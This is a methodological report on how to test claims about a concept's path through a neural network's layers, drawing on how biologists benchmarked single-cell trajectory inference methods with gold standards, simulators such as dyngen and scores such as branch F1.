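# Testing claims about how concepts develop across the layers of a neural network

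## What a claim about a concept's path through the layers says

Interpretability researchers study what a trained neural network computes between its input and output. Much of their work concerns concepts, which are properties a human can name, such as negation or sentiment. They look for traces of a concept in the network's activations, the numbers it produces internally. Because a network produces these numbers layer by layer, it is natural to describe what happens as a series of stages. A concept might appear at layer 4, sharpen until layer 9, split in two and fade before the end. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) calls concept formation "a depth-extended process, not a single-layer event".

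In this report, a depth trajectory is the claimed history of one concept from layer to layer in a single forward pass (one run of the network on one input). It covers where the concept appears, what it comes from, how it changes and where it ends. A depth trajectory is easy to draw, but it is hard to check because nobody knows the true history for most networks. Biologists who reconstruct how cells develop have had the same problem and have made progress by scoring their methods on simulated cells and on cells whose ancestry they had recorded. Doing the same for networks requires knowing which claims a depth trajectory contains, and most contain several.

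### One sentence in a small transformer

GPT-2 small is an early language model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. Like nearly all current language models, it is a transformer. Given the sentence "You never fail.", it splits the text into the tokens "You", "never", "fail" and the full stop, and gives each token a vector of 768 numbers. At the start, the vector at "fail" reflects only that word and its position. In each layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron transforms the vector at each position separately. Because attention in GPT-2 cannot copy information from later tokens to earlier ones, the vector at "never" cannot contain information from "fail". GPT-2 can therefore represent that the failure is negated only at "fail" or later.

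A layer adds to the vector and does not replace it. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, write the update as

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$$

where $x_l$ is the vector arriving at layer $l$ and $F_l$ is the layer's own computation. After twelve layers the vector at "fail" is therefore the starting vector plus twelve additions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They point out that content, once added, stays there unless a later layer actively deletes it, and they saw hints that some components do so by adding the negative of what is already present.

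A vector of 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space. Researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, so that a point further along the direction has more of the concept. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction in several ways. The simplest was to subtract the average vector at negative adjectives from the average at positive ones. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from one layer's activations, and took the direction from its weights. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, these two directions had a cosine similarity of 99.1% (100% means the same direction). A third method, which sorts the vectors into two clusters without using labels, gave a direction with a cosine similarity of only 79.4% to the probe's.

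They then used the cluster direction to track sentiment in a passage beginning "You never fail". At "fail", the reading was negative in the first couple of layers and correctly became positive a few layers later. Across 27 examples of negated words, the reading flipped between layers 1 and 10 in 96% of cases with the cluster direction, 100% with the probe's direction and 78% with one from principal component analysis, so the result depends somewhat on the method.

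This is a small example of a depth trajectory. Tigges and colleagues took the cluster direction from the first layer and applied it to all the later ones. If the direction that represents sentiment changes across layers, the measurement at layer 10 may reflect something else.

Probes and averages need a human to name the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network, trained to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

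$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b$$

Here $h$ is a long list of numbers, almost all zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, called a feature, that researchers treat as a unit of representation. In the default set-up of *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024), the dictionary is 64 times as long as the vector, and all but the 32 largest entries of $h$ are set to zero. For GPT-2 small that makes 49,152 features, of which at most 32 are active at "fail" in any one layer. Most researchers train a separate SAE for each layer, so feature 512 at layer 10 and feature 512 at layer 11 share only a number. Connecting the two layers requires a matching rule for deciding which layer 11 feature is the same as, or descends from, a given layer 10 feature.

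### Four claims that travel together

Suppose someone reports that GPT-2 detects negation in its middle layers and uses it to reverse the sentiment of "fail" by layer 10. A report like that can contain at least four kinds of claim. Two more terms help separate them. A concept's birth layer is the first layer at which it is present by some stated criterion. Ablation means removing a direction or component from the activations and measuring what changes.

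| Claim | Example | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | A probe can read negation at "fail" in layer 10 | On new sentences, the probe does no better than one trained on shuffled labels |
| Order | Negation forms before sentiment | Under one criterion, on the same sentences and at the same token, sentiment has the earlier birth layer |
| Identity | This feature at layer 11 is that one at layer 10 | On new text the two are active on different inputs, or ablating the earlier one leaves the later one as it was |
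| Branching | One representation at layer 6 became two by layer 9 | Both were already separately readable at layer 6, or ablating the supposed parent changes only one of them |

Two studies of GPT-2 small located negation in quite different layers, even though presence seems the easiest kind of claim to test. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) used activation patching. They ran the model on a phrase such as "can jump", saved an internal activation, and inserted it into the run on "cannot jump" to measure how far the next-word prediction moved. The most influential attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention step) were mostly in layers 4 to 6. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, Hatua (2025) also patched activations, using pairs like "nice" and "not nice", and found that simple negation had its strongest effect at layer 11,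 the last layer when counting from 0. None of the contextual effects in that study peaked in layers 4 to 7.

The two results may be compatible, because the experiments measured different things. Al Mofael and colleagues patched the output of attention at the last token of a phrase and scored the next word. Hatua scored a sentiment probe attached to the final layer. If Hatua's patch replaces the whole residual stream, a large effect at layer 11 is almost guaranteed, because the stream already holds everything the probe will read.

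Neither study is solid enough to settle the matter. Hatua reports that seven of fifteen phenomena peak in layers 0 to 2, which conflicts with the report that thirteen of the fifteen have layers 9, 10 and 11 as their top three. When Al Mofael and colleagues switched off the heads they had chosen, GPT-2's sensitivity to negation fell on their own sentences but rose slightly on an outside benchmark of 360 pairs. This is decent evidence that the heads affect negation, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 computes negation there. The claim that "negation is at layer 5" means little unless it specifies a measure, a component and a token.

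All of this also applies to claims about the order in which two concepts form, which have a further ambiguity about what the second concept is. Hatua found that the sentiment of single words has its effect in layers 0 to 3. So at "fail", the word's negative sentiment probably comes before any effect of "never", while the phrase's positive sentiment comes after it. "Negation forms before sentiment" is then true only if "sentiment" means the sentiment of the phrase.

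The layer at which a concept appears also depends on the token. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) uses patching and finds that negation reaches the final token of a prompt mainly through other tokens. It passes into words such as "the capital of" at around layers 8 to 11, and the effect of those and other tokens on the final one peaks at around layers 22 to 25. The direct route from the negating word has little effect. One concept in one prompt can therefore have two birth layers more than ten layers apart. Even if concepts always appeared in the same order, that would not show that the later ones depend on the earlier ones. To test whether sentiment at layer 10 depends on negation at layer 5, a researcher has to ablate negation at layer 5 and check whether the sentiment still flips.

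Identity is harder still, because it depends on the matching rule. Henry's companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), reports that a concept's direction rotates substantially between layers before it settles. If so, a rule that compares directions will miss a concept that is still present. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem for image networks in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*. A low score when they apply one layer's SAE to another layer may mean that the feature has disappeared, or that it is present in a rotated or split form. They therefore also train a fresh SAE at the second location, look for the best match there, and keep the higher score.

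The threshold for a match is half of the feature's best score anywhere else, so any feature with a positive score elsewhere gets at least one relative, however weak. This guards against missed matches but lets in false ones. The rule can find a feature's strongest trail but cannot show that there is none. Ablation is a useful second check, but other components sometimes compensate for the missing piece and make a real ancestor look irrelevant.

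A claim that a concept branched requires two identity claims, one linking each descendant to the original concept, plus the claim that the descendants were not already distinct at the earlier layer. A small SAE dictionary can make two concepts look like one at that layer. Attention can also bring in the second representation from another token, in which case the original concept did not split. In the example sentence, the negative sentiment of the word "fail" may well stay in the residual stream beside the new positive sentiment of the phrase. An observer who finds one representation at layer 1 and two at layer 10 could then conclude that the concept branched, even though GPT-2 kept the old content and added something new.

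### Depth, training and the ordering of inputs

Three kinds of study use similar language about features that emerge, move and die. Studies of depth trajectories look at one forward pass through a network with fixed weights. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, track features across training checkpoints, which are saved copies of the network from different points in training, so the births and deaths they describe happen over training time. Järve and colleagues track features across both layers and training time, and use "migration" to mean that the layer where a feature is easiest to detect changes during training.

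The third kind uses tools from cell biology, where trajectory inference orders single cells along a developmental path based on their gene activity. A cell's position on that path is called its pseudotime. Civale, Semeraro and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Layers Encode Optimal Biological Representations in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, compute pseudotime from a network's representations of cells. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, compute it from SAE representations of neuron images. Both analyses order the inputs rather than follow a concept through the layers.

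### What a network researcher knows that a biologist does not

Biologists need pseudotime because most methods for measuring the activity of all of a cell's genes destroy the cell, so the usual data set is a snapshot of many different cells, each measured once. *Live-seq enables temporal transcriptomic recording of single cells* presents an exception that keeps the cell alive. *Integrating Dynamical Systems Modeling with Spatiotemporal scRNA-Seq Data Analysis* explains that pseudotime methods rank the cells using the shape of the data or prior biological knowledge. The direction in which a cell is changing also has to be inferred. The ratio of freshly made to processed RNA hints at it, as *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models* describes. According to the Live-seq paper, the resulting paths are statistical expectations, not the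 route that any actual cell took.

In GPT-2, layer 5 comes before layer 6 by construction. A researcher can record how every layer represents the same sentence, and can rerun that sentence with one component removed as often as they like. This is why Peng and colleagues borrow their method from genetics. Biologists knock out a gene and then restore it to see whether the lost function comes back, and the same experiment on a network takes only another forward pass.

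We still don't know which feature corresponds to which, which descends from which, or whether a given change is a development at all. The last question is easy to overlook, and an example from cell biology shows why it matters. *Trajectory inference from single-cell genomics data with a process time model* (2025) includes a negative control (data known to lack the claimed structure) made up of four simulated clusters of cells with no development between them. Slingshot, a trajectory inference method, could still produce a path through the clusters, and a second tool then picked out genes that seemed to change along it. Layer-by-layer probes carry a similar risk, because they produce one score per layer whatever the network is doing, and those scores can be plotted as a curve even if nothing is developing.

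### Where the comparison breaks

A network can often do without a given layer, whereas a cell has to exist before it can divide. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and similar models, and the altered models kept 72–95% of the original prediction accuracy. Only the first layer, and in some models the last, proved critical. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) reports that performance declines gradually, without collapsing, when the middle layers run in random or reverse order. A claim that negation forms at layer 5 and sentiment at layer 6 may therefore describe an order that the network hardly depends on. However, these results are averages over a lot of text, and a particular concept could still need its layers in sequence.

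A layer's number also doesn't tell us how far a concept has developed. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) finds that in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families, the second half of the layers contributes much less than the first. It also finds that a shallow model's layers correspond best to layers at the same relative depth in a deeper model, as if the deeper model spread the same work over more steps.

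The other big difference is that a transformer's residual stream carries old content forward by default, whereas cells have to maintain their state. Finding a concept at layers 5, 6 and 7 is therefore weak evidence that layers 6 and 7 did anything to it. Because content carries forward, Lawson and colleagues expected features to stay active once they switched on, and trained a single SAE on all the layers to observe this. But for any one token, a feature was often active at only one layer, and that layer varied from token to token. Rotation could explain this, and so could the SAE itself. The residual stream grows in size with depth, so a component that stays constant becomes a smaller share of the whole and may drop out of the top 32 even though it is still there.

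Some recent models also change the default. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that replaces the ordinary residual connection with what its developers call manifold-constrained hyper-connections. These keep several residual streams side by side and mix them at every layer. Peng and colleagues give the update as

$$x_{l+1} = H_{\text{res}}\,x_l + H_{\text{post}}^{\top} F_l(H_{\text{pre}}\,x_l)$$

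where $x_l$ now has one row per stream, $H_{\text{res}}$ mixes the streams, $H_{\text{pre}}$ combines them into the layer's input and $H_{\text{post}}$ spreads its output back over them. The rows and columns of $H_{\text{res}}$ each sum to one, so mixing preserves the total over all streams. Old content still carries forward, but it can move from one stream to another, and a probe on a single stream could record a birth or a death where there was only a transfer.

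Kimi (2026) built its K3 model on a different change, Attention Residuals. Raschka explains in *attention residuals* that this method uses learned weights to determine how much each earlier depth contributes to the current representation. A concept could then fade at one layer and return at a later one because the weights differ between the layers, even though no layer deleted it or computed it again.

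## How biologists scored methods that reconstruct cell development

By 2019, biologists had more than 70 tools for trajectory inference, which often gave contradictory results on the same cells. *A comparison of single-cell trajectory inference methods* (Saelens, Cannoodt and colleagues, 2019) tested 45 of them on 110 real and 229 synthetic data sets, each with a reference answer to score against. Much of the work was deciding what counts as a correct answer and how to measure a method's distance from it, and anyone checking a depth trajectory has to make the same decisions.

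### Putting unlike outputs into one format

The tools returned different kinds of output. Some gave each cell a single number, its pseudotime. Others grouped the cells into clusters and connected the clusters, or gave each cell a probability of reaching each of several end states. The accuracy of a list of numbers can't be compared directly with that of a graph of clusters.

Saelens and colleagues therefore converted every output and every reference answer into one format. In this format, milestones are points in the developmental process, and edges of a given length join them into a network called the topology. Each cell has percentages that add up to 100 and show its position between milestones, so a cell 30% of the way from milestone A to milestone B is 70% A and 30% B. The format also allows "regions of delayed commitment" near a fork, where a cell can be between three or more milestones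 because it has not yet committed to a branch.

The team sorted the outputs into seven groups and wrote a converter for each. A plain list of pseudotimes becomes a line between two milestones, and a cyclical pseudotime becomes a ring of three milestones. If a tool only assigns cells to clusters, the converter places every cell exactly on a milestone, so the trajectory has no order within a cluster. Conversion can therefore affect a tool's score. The team asked the tools' developers to check how it had handled their software. About a third replied, and the team then improved the code.

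Some methods needed prior information to run, such as a starting cell or the number of end states. The team took this information from the reference answer, which gave those methods a small part of the solution. In an earlier round of the benchmark, with 29 methods, this made no major difference to performance.

### Gold and silver standards

For real cells, Saelens and colleagues called the reference answer a gold standard if the cells were grouped by something other than their gene expression, such as physical sorting or the time of collection. Otherwise they called it a silver standard, usually because the original researchers had clustered the cells by gene expression.

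A silver standard can share errors with the trajectory method because both use the same expression data. If the clustering behind the standard wrongly split one population in two, a method that makes the same mistake gets a good score. Similarly, if a researcher checks an SAE-based account of a concept against a probe trained on the same activations, agreement between the two is useful but only silver-standard evidence.

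Even the gold standard is weaker than its name suggests. The groups of cells came from independent evidence, but the connections between groups came from the original study, whose researchers had either validated them or judged them the most likely. The team also placed all the cells in a group at the same milestone, and gave every edge a length of one when there was no timing data. Researchers can therefore use a real data set to check whether a method put progenitors before mature cells, but not whether it ordered the progenitors correctly among themselves.

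Synthetic data have exact answers but are less realistic. The team used four simulators and matched their output to real data sets in size, number of changing genes and rate of missing measurements. Methods' overall scores on the silver-standard and synthetic data correlated with their scores on gold-standard data at 0.5 to 0.9. The team took this as support for both the simulations and the gold standards. I think that's reasonable for the upper end of the range, but with a correlation of 0.5, a method could easily do well on simulated cells and badly on real ones.

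### Four scores and what each one misses

Saelens and colleagues chose their scores by writing down rules that a good score should obey, altering data sets in controlled ways, and checking whether each candidate score responded as it should. This took several attempts, and the team replaced three of its four accuracy scores between the preprint and the final version, as it recalls in a blog post also titled *A comparison of single-cell trajectory inference methods*.

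| Score | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Topology (Hamming-Ipsen-Mikhailov, or HIM) | The two milestone networks | Cells in the wrong place on a correct network |
| Branch assignment (F1) | Which cells share a branch | The order of cells within a branch |
| Cell position (correlation) | Distances between cells along the trajectory | A wrong shape that keeps most distances in order |
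| Marker genes (weighted correlation) | Which genes matter most along the trajectory | Errors that leave the same genes important |

HIM combines two distances between networks, neither of which uses the cells. The Hamming distance reflects differences in edge lengths, and the Ipsen-Mikhailov distance reflects differences in how many connections the milestones have.

The position score is based on the assumption that a cell in the right place is also the right distance from every other cell. The team sampled 100 cells from the reference and 100 from the prediction, and measured the distance along the trajectory from each sampled cell to every other cell. The score is the rank correlation between the distances in the reference and those in the prediction.

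For marker genes, the team trained random forests (collections of decision trees) to relate each gene's activity to a cell's distance from the milestones. This gave each gene one importance value for the reference and one for the prediction. The score is the correlation between the two sets of values, with more weight on genes that are important in the reference.

The branch score is the easiest to work through by hand. It starts from the Jaccard similarity of two branches, which is the number of cells they share divided by the number of cells in either:

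$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose the true trajectory has 100 cells, with 40 on a trunk and 30 on each of two branches, and a method returns one unbranched line. The line contains all 100 cells, so its similarity to the trunk is 40/100, and its similarity to each branch is 30/100. Recovery is the average, over the true branches, of the best match in the prediction:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{0.40+0.30+0.30}{3}\approx 0.33$$

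Relevance does the same in the other direction. The prediction has only one branch, whose best match is the trunk, so relevance is 0.40. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.33\times 0.40}{0.33+0.40}\approx 0.36$$

A method that missed the only fork in the data still gets an F1 of 0.36, so a score well above zero does not mean that it found any branching. Swapping the two, so that the truth is a line and the method invents the fork, changes recovery to 0.40 and relevance to 0.33 but leaves F1 at 0.36. F1 alone therefore cannot distinguish a missed fork from a false one.

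Some false branches also lower the score much less than others. If the method reproduces the original tree but splits one 30-cell branch into two branches of 15, recovery is 0.83, relevance is 0.75 and F1 is 0.79. A researcher who cares mainly about whether a split is real would find that score misleadingly high.

The position score, by contrast, can be fairly high for the unbranched line, even though the line misses the fork completely. If the line puts every cell at the right distance from the start, the distances within the trunk and within each branch are correct. Only the distances between the two branches are wrong, because the line puts cells from opposite tips side by side.

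To rank the methods, the team first rescaled each score against the other methods' scores on the same data set. It then averaged in stages, so that the many linear data sets would not dominate, and took the geometric mean of the four scores. The result measures how a method compares with the others, not how close it came to the truth. A run that crashed, took more than an hour or exceeded the memory limit counted as zero, so the result also reflects software failures.

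### What the benchmark found

No method was best everywhere, and methods often ranked differently on the four scores. Monocle and PAGA Tree did better on topology, while Slingshot was better at ordering cells and assigning them to the right branches. In the earlier round with 29 methods, tools that could only produce linear trajectories ordered cells best, even when the true trajectory branched. In a network, too, evidence for the order of two concepts may be of little use for judging whether one of them branched.

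Results also depended strongly on the true topology. Slingshot typically did better on simple shapes, and PAGA, pCreode and RaceID/StemID did better on trees and more complex graphs. This is partly because the methods were biased towards certain shapes. Slingshot tended to return too few branches, whereas PAGA, pCreode and Monocle DDRTree tended to return complex shapes. A method that usually returns trees will score well on datasets whose true topology is a tree, even if it can't distinguish a tree from a line.

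Getting the topology exactly right was hard. In the earlier round, with default settings, Slingshot recovered it for about half of the data sets with a single fork or merger. Monocle DDRTree was by far the best at recovering trees, but it got the correct one in only 12% of cases. It also often returned a tree when the data contained only a line, a cycle or one fork.

Saelens and colleagues then asked how much a user gains by trying several methods. They counted a result as near-best if its overall score was at least 95% of the highest score on that data set. One method gave a near-best result about 27% of the time. With six others added, at least one of the seven did so up to 74% of the time.

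The jump to 74% is good evidence that the methods have different strengths, but it overstates what a user would gain. A user without a reference answer does not know which of the seven results is near-best. "Near-best" is also relative to the other methods, so if all of them do badly on a data set, the least bad result still counts as near-best. The team advised confirming a trajectory with several methods, including some that assume less about its shape. Agreement makes a result more credible, although methods that share an algorithm can also share its errors.

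### Stability and simple baselines

A trustworthy method should give similar results when the data change slightly. The team ran each method on ten random subsamples, each with 95% of the cells and 95% of the genes, and compared successive results using the same kinds of score. Methods with a fixed topology were stable because they produce the same topology every time. Among methods that infer the topology from the data, Slingshot was more stable than PAGA, which was more stable than pCreode and Monocle DDRTree.

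Running a tool twice on identical data would have been a poor test of its stability. According to the team's blog post, quite a few tools "fake stability" by resetting the random number generator to the same state on every run. Such a tool gives the same output for the same data, but a small change in the data could still produce a very different trajectory.

The benchmark also included three simple control methods that take only a few lines of code. All three start with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the cells vary most. One orders the cells along the first direction. Another orders them by their angle around the origin in the plane of the first two directions, which gives a cycle. The third groups the cells into clusters and joins the clusters with the shortest possible tree. Many published tools follow much the same steps as the third, so comparing them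 with it is a fair test of whether their added complexity helps.

These baselines are not negative controls, because every data set in the benchmark came from some dynamic process. The scores could therefore show that a method had drawn the wrong trajectory, but not how often it would draw one where none existed. This gap matters because Slingshot can find a path through four unrelated clusters. The team had earlier listed data without a clear trajectory among its planned additions.

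### How dyngen simulates a cell

One of the four simulators was dyngen, which members of the same team built. Cannoodt, Saelens and colleagues (2021), in *Spearheading future omics analyses using dyngen, a multi-modal simulator of single cells*, describe a later version that simulates individual molecules. (The 2019 benchmark used an earlier one, based on differential equations with added noise.)

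A user starts by choosing a backbone, a small network of gene modules that switch each other on or off. A chain in which each module activates the next gives a linear trajectory. If the last module represses the first, the trajectory becomes a cycle. If two modules repress each other and each leads into its own chain, the trajectory forks.

dyngen then fills in the genes. It assigns transcription factors, the proteins that control other genes, to the modules, and they inherit the modules' connections. It adds target genes, with connections sampled from published gene networks, and housekeeping genes that have no link to the developmental process.

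Next, the network becomes a set of chemical reactions. For each gene, dyngen counts three kinds of molecule: freshly made RNA, processed RNA and protein. Reactions create, convert or destroy them one at a time. The key reaction is transcription, which makes new RNA. For a gene with one regulator, its rate is

$$f(y)=r\,\frac{\alpha_0+\alpha_1\nu}{1+\nu},\qquad \nu=\left(\frac{y}{k}\right)^{n}$$

where $y$ is the amount of the regulator, $k$ is the amount at which it occupies the gene half the time, and $n$ sets how sharply the gene responds. The gene's relative activity is $\alpha_0$ without the regulator and $\alpha_1$ with it, and $r$ is the maximum rate. For a pure repressor, $\alpha_0=1$ and $\alpha_1=0$, so the rate is $r/(1+\nu)$. With $n=2$, a repressor at $y=k$ halves the rate, and three times as much cuts it to a tenth.

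Two modules that repress each other produce a fork because whichever gets slightly ahead by chance slows the other down. This weakens the repression on the leading module and lets it pull further ahead. The randomness comes from Gillespie's algorithm, which dyngen uses to simulate the reactions. At each step, the algorithm draws a random waiting time and triggers one reaction, with faster reactions more likely to be chosen. Two simulated cells can therefore start in the same state and end up on different branches.

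Finally, dyngen imitates the experiment. It samples cells from the simulations, either as one snapshot or at several time points. It then samples molecules from each cell, basing the number detected on a real data set. The methods being tested receive only these incomplete counts.

The reference trajectory comes from a separate set of simulations. The user specifies which modules may change on each section of the backbone, and dyngen runs each section with only those changes allowed. It then places every simulated cell at the point on this reference whose expression profile correlates best with its own. So the topology is known because the user designed it, but a cell's exact position is an estimate. Even with a designed topology, cells in the simplest fork can switch branches later unless the user adds safeguards.

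### What a simulation can and cannot certify

Cannoodt and colleagues used the simulator dyngen to test RNA velocity tools, which use the ratio of unprocessed to processed RNA to predict whether a gene's activity is rising or falling. They simulated 42 data sets and recorded the true rate of change of every gene, which no experiment provides. The tools mostly predicted the direction of movement along the trajectory well, with three quarters of the scores above about 0.6. Their estimates for individual genes were nevertheless poor, with three quarters of the correlations with the truth below about 0.16.

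Simulators also allow exact interventions. To find how much a regulator affects a gene in a particular cell, dyngen sets the regulator to zero and recalculates the gene's transcription rate. This is similar to an ablation in a neural network, except that the simulator's equations can be used to explain the result.

Failure on a simple simulated fork is strong evidence against a method, at least for forks of that kind. Success is harder to interpret. dyngen assumes that each cell's contents are well mixed and that cells do not influence one another, so it cannot be used to test how well a method works on cells that exchange signals. Methods that share a simulation's assumptions also have an advantage on it, and the same will be true of networks with planted features.

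In *FIERCE*, Calderoni, Romano and colleagues (2026) tested a method that estimates how a cell's potential to develop is changing. The method normally uses a general map of protein interactions, but they replaced this map with the gene network that had generated the test data. On ten dyngen data sets of 5,000 cells with one fork each, FIERCE came first, followed by Monocle 3, Slingshot and RNA velocity. On real blood cells with recorded lineages, however, RNA velocity had a mean F1 of 0.54, compared with 0.52 for FIERCE, 0.48 for Monocle 3 and 0.44 for Slingshot.

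RNA velocity ranked last on simulated cells but first on real ones. The simulated network may have given FIERCE an advantage, but the two tests also used different scoring methods. On the simulations, Calderoni and colleagues used their own measure, which checks whether genes that should become more active do so along the predicted path. On the real cells, they scored whether each method predicted the cell's eventual type. The simulated result is therefore weak evidence about how FIERCE would rank on real tissue.

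### How researchers test new methods now

The 2019 benchmark left behind shared data and shared scores, and researchers still use both. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A model-based factorization method for scRNA data unveils bifurcating transcriptional modules*, divided its 339 data sets into 100 for tuning their method, MGPfact, and 239 for testing it. This matters because a method tuned on the test data can look better than it is. Among eight methods, MGPfact came second overall, with 0.534 to TinGa's 0.563. It came first on branch assignment but only sixth on cell position, so the scores still disagree. Its winning branch score averaged 0.482, which is not far above the 0.36 that a method gets in the worked example for missing the fork altogether. (The two numbers are only loosely comparable, since the average covers many topologies.)

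A weakness of most of these tests is that the people who ran them also developed one of the competing methods. Cheng, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *PHLOWER leverages single-cell multimodal data to infer complex, multi-branching cell differentiation trajectories*, used the established scores on ten simulated trees with 5 to 18 branches and on 33 real data sets from the 2019 collection. Their method ranked first on both. The runners-up were PAGA and RaceID on the simulated trees, but Monocle3 and pCreode on the real data. They chose real data sets with a single root and at least three branches, which suits a method for complex trees, but the results show little about how it handles development without branches. Even the 2019 team was not entirely neutral, because it had developed SCORPIUS, one of the few methods it found to perform consistently well.

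Sometimes a method receives part of the correct answer as input. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced BayesTraj, which takes the true branching structure as an input, in *A semi-supervised Bayesian approach for marker gene trajectory inference*. They recognised that this made a topology score meaningless, so they scored only the order of the cells on their simulations. BayesTraj had the highest rank correlation with true time among twelve methods. That supports its ordering of cells when the tree is already known, which is a much easier problem than finding the tree.

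*VeloTree* (2026) tests a method on dyngen data with one fork, a three-way fork and two successive forks. The method's pseudotime depends on how many cells come earlier, whereas dyngen's measures distance along the simulated path. The two values can differ even if every cell is in the right order, so *VeloTree* compares only the orderings.

Papers that adopt a shared score can also misdescribe what it measures. Reversing the order of all the cells within a branch would leave branch F1 unchanged, yet *Differentiable graph clustering with structural grouping for single-cell RNA-seq data* describes it as a measure of how accurately cells are ordered along branches. The paper also applies HIM and branch F1 to only one synthetic tree, of 8,429 cells, which can't show whether a method is biased toward producing trees.

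Some of the newest work uses a different main score, the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least total movement needed to turn the predicted population of cells into the observed one. *Beyond Continuity* (2026) introduces a method called USB and tests it on a dyngen data set of 728 cells, in which one branch of the fork has more cells than the other. USB is one of the two best methods at every time point. In *Elysium* (2026), a newer method comes second to USB on dyngen data but has the lowest average distance on all four real data sets.

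A low Wasserstein distance means the predicted population closely matches the observed one at a given time. It does not establish which earlier cells gave rise to which later ones, since different histories can lead to the same population. *Elysium* also includes a harder test, in which the method must predict a time point left out of its training data. The method did best on three of the four real data sets, and on one it reduced the average distance from 10.175 to 9.770. Predicting unseen data is better evidence than closely fitting data already seen, but this test still doesn't check whether the method traced the cells' ancestry correctly.

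Some papers now also include negative controls. *Exploratory trajectory inference reveals convergent lineages for CD8 T cells* uses six dyngen backbones and adds a sample of blood cells in which the method should find no trajectory. *TrAGEDy*, which addresses the related task of matching the stages of two trajectories, uses dyngen to make two pairs that share stages and one that does not. One such control can expose a method that always finds something, but estimating how often a method raises a false alarm would take many more.

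## False, missed and merging branches in cell data

An overall score doesn't show which mistake a method made. The mistakes are easier to see when several methods are run on the same cells. *Slingshot* (Street, Risso and colleagues, 2018) makes this comparison on 616 cells from the olfactory epithelium of adult mice, the tissue in the nose that detects smells. Stem cells in this tissue produce three kinds of mature cell: sensory neurons, microvillous cells, and supporting cells called sustentacular cells. Sustentacular cells form directly from the stem cells, while the other two kinds form through an intermediate stage of dividing cells. The correct trajectory therefore has two forks and three lineages (paths from the starting cells to one endpoint).

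| Method | Lineages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion pseudotime | 9 | Found the neurons and sustentacular cells, plus several spurious endpoints |
| Monocle 2 | 2 | Ended one lineage at globose basal cells, a known transitional type, and put sustentacular and microvillous cells in both |
| TSCAN | 2 | Had similar problems to Monocle 2 |
| Monocle (original) | 3, set by the user | Found the neurons and sustentacular cells, but ended the third lineage at globose basal cells |
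| Slingshot | 3 | Matched the known biology |

The comparison used prior biological knowledge as the reference answer, and the team gave Slingshot some of that knowledge, namely where development starts and that sustentacular cells are an endpoint. Slingshot found the other two endpoints without this help, and later experiments confirmed the order of its two forks, which is good evidence for this trajectory. It is weaker evidence that Slingshot is the better method, because its own developers ran the comparison and most of the other methods could not take a known endpoint as input.

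### Why methods add, miss or misplace branches

Some errors come from limits on what a method can return. Wishbone allows only one fork, so it cannot describe a tissue with three endpoints. It also failed when Street and colleagues removed the microvillous lineage, which left only one fork in the data, so this limit was not its only problem. The original Monocle requires the user to set the number of lineages. Even with the right number, it assigned one lineage to a transitional cell type, so a correct count does not show that the branches are correct.

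Slingshot and TSCAN group the cells into clusters and join the clusters with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects everything. A tree has no loops, so it cannot show two branches merging. It also connects every cluster, so it cannot show that two groups of cells are unrelated. According to *Spatially and Temporally Distributed Complexity*, most methods can find only chains and trees, because restricting the search makes it efficient.

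The number of clusters also affects how many forks a method finds. There are $K^{K-2}$ ways to join $K$ clusters into a tree, and $K!/2$ of them are chains, with no forks. With five clusters, 60 of the 125 possible trees are chains. With ten, fewer than 2% are. Trees fitted to real data are not random, but noise has more chances to create a fork when there are more clusters. On simulated cells with one true fork, Slingshot often missed it when the cells were in three clusters, and began to add false forks when there were many clusters.

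Noise can produce a false branch even in a simple data set. Street and colleagues took 212 muscle cells that form a single lineage and drew 50 random subsamples, each with about 63% of the cells. Joining clusters with a tree mostly gave a stable order, but it occasionally produced a false branch.

A poor measure of distance can have the same effect. On the olfactory cells, the ordinary distance between cluster centres created a false fork early in development. Slingshot instead uses

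$$d(i,j)^2=(m_i-m_j)^{\top}(V_i+V_j)^{-1}(m_i-m_j)$$

where the vector $m_i$ gives the centre of cluster $i$ and the matrix $V_i$ describes its spread in each direction. In one dimension, this is the squared gap between the centres divided by the sum of the variances. Suppose cluster A has a variance of 1. Cluster B is 6 units away and long, with a variance of 8, while cluster C is 5 units away and compact, with a variance of 1. Ordinary distance links A to C. The adjusted measure gives 36/9 = 4 for B and 25/2 = 12.5 for C, so it links A to B, whose cells extend towards A.

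Uneven sampling can also cause errors. Yang (2026), in *Computational blueprints for cell fate programming*, lists sampling density among the choices that can change a reconstructed trajectory. If an experiment catches very few cells between an intermediate stage and the next one, the later stage may lie closer to some other cluster, and the tree will attach it there. This creates a false fork and leaves the intermediate stage with only one link, so it looks like an endpoint. The globose basal cells may have become an endpoint in this way, although the comparison does not establish the cause.

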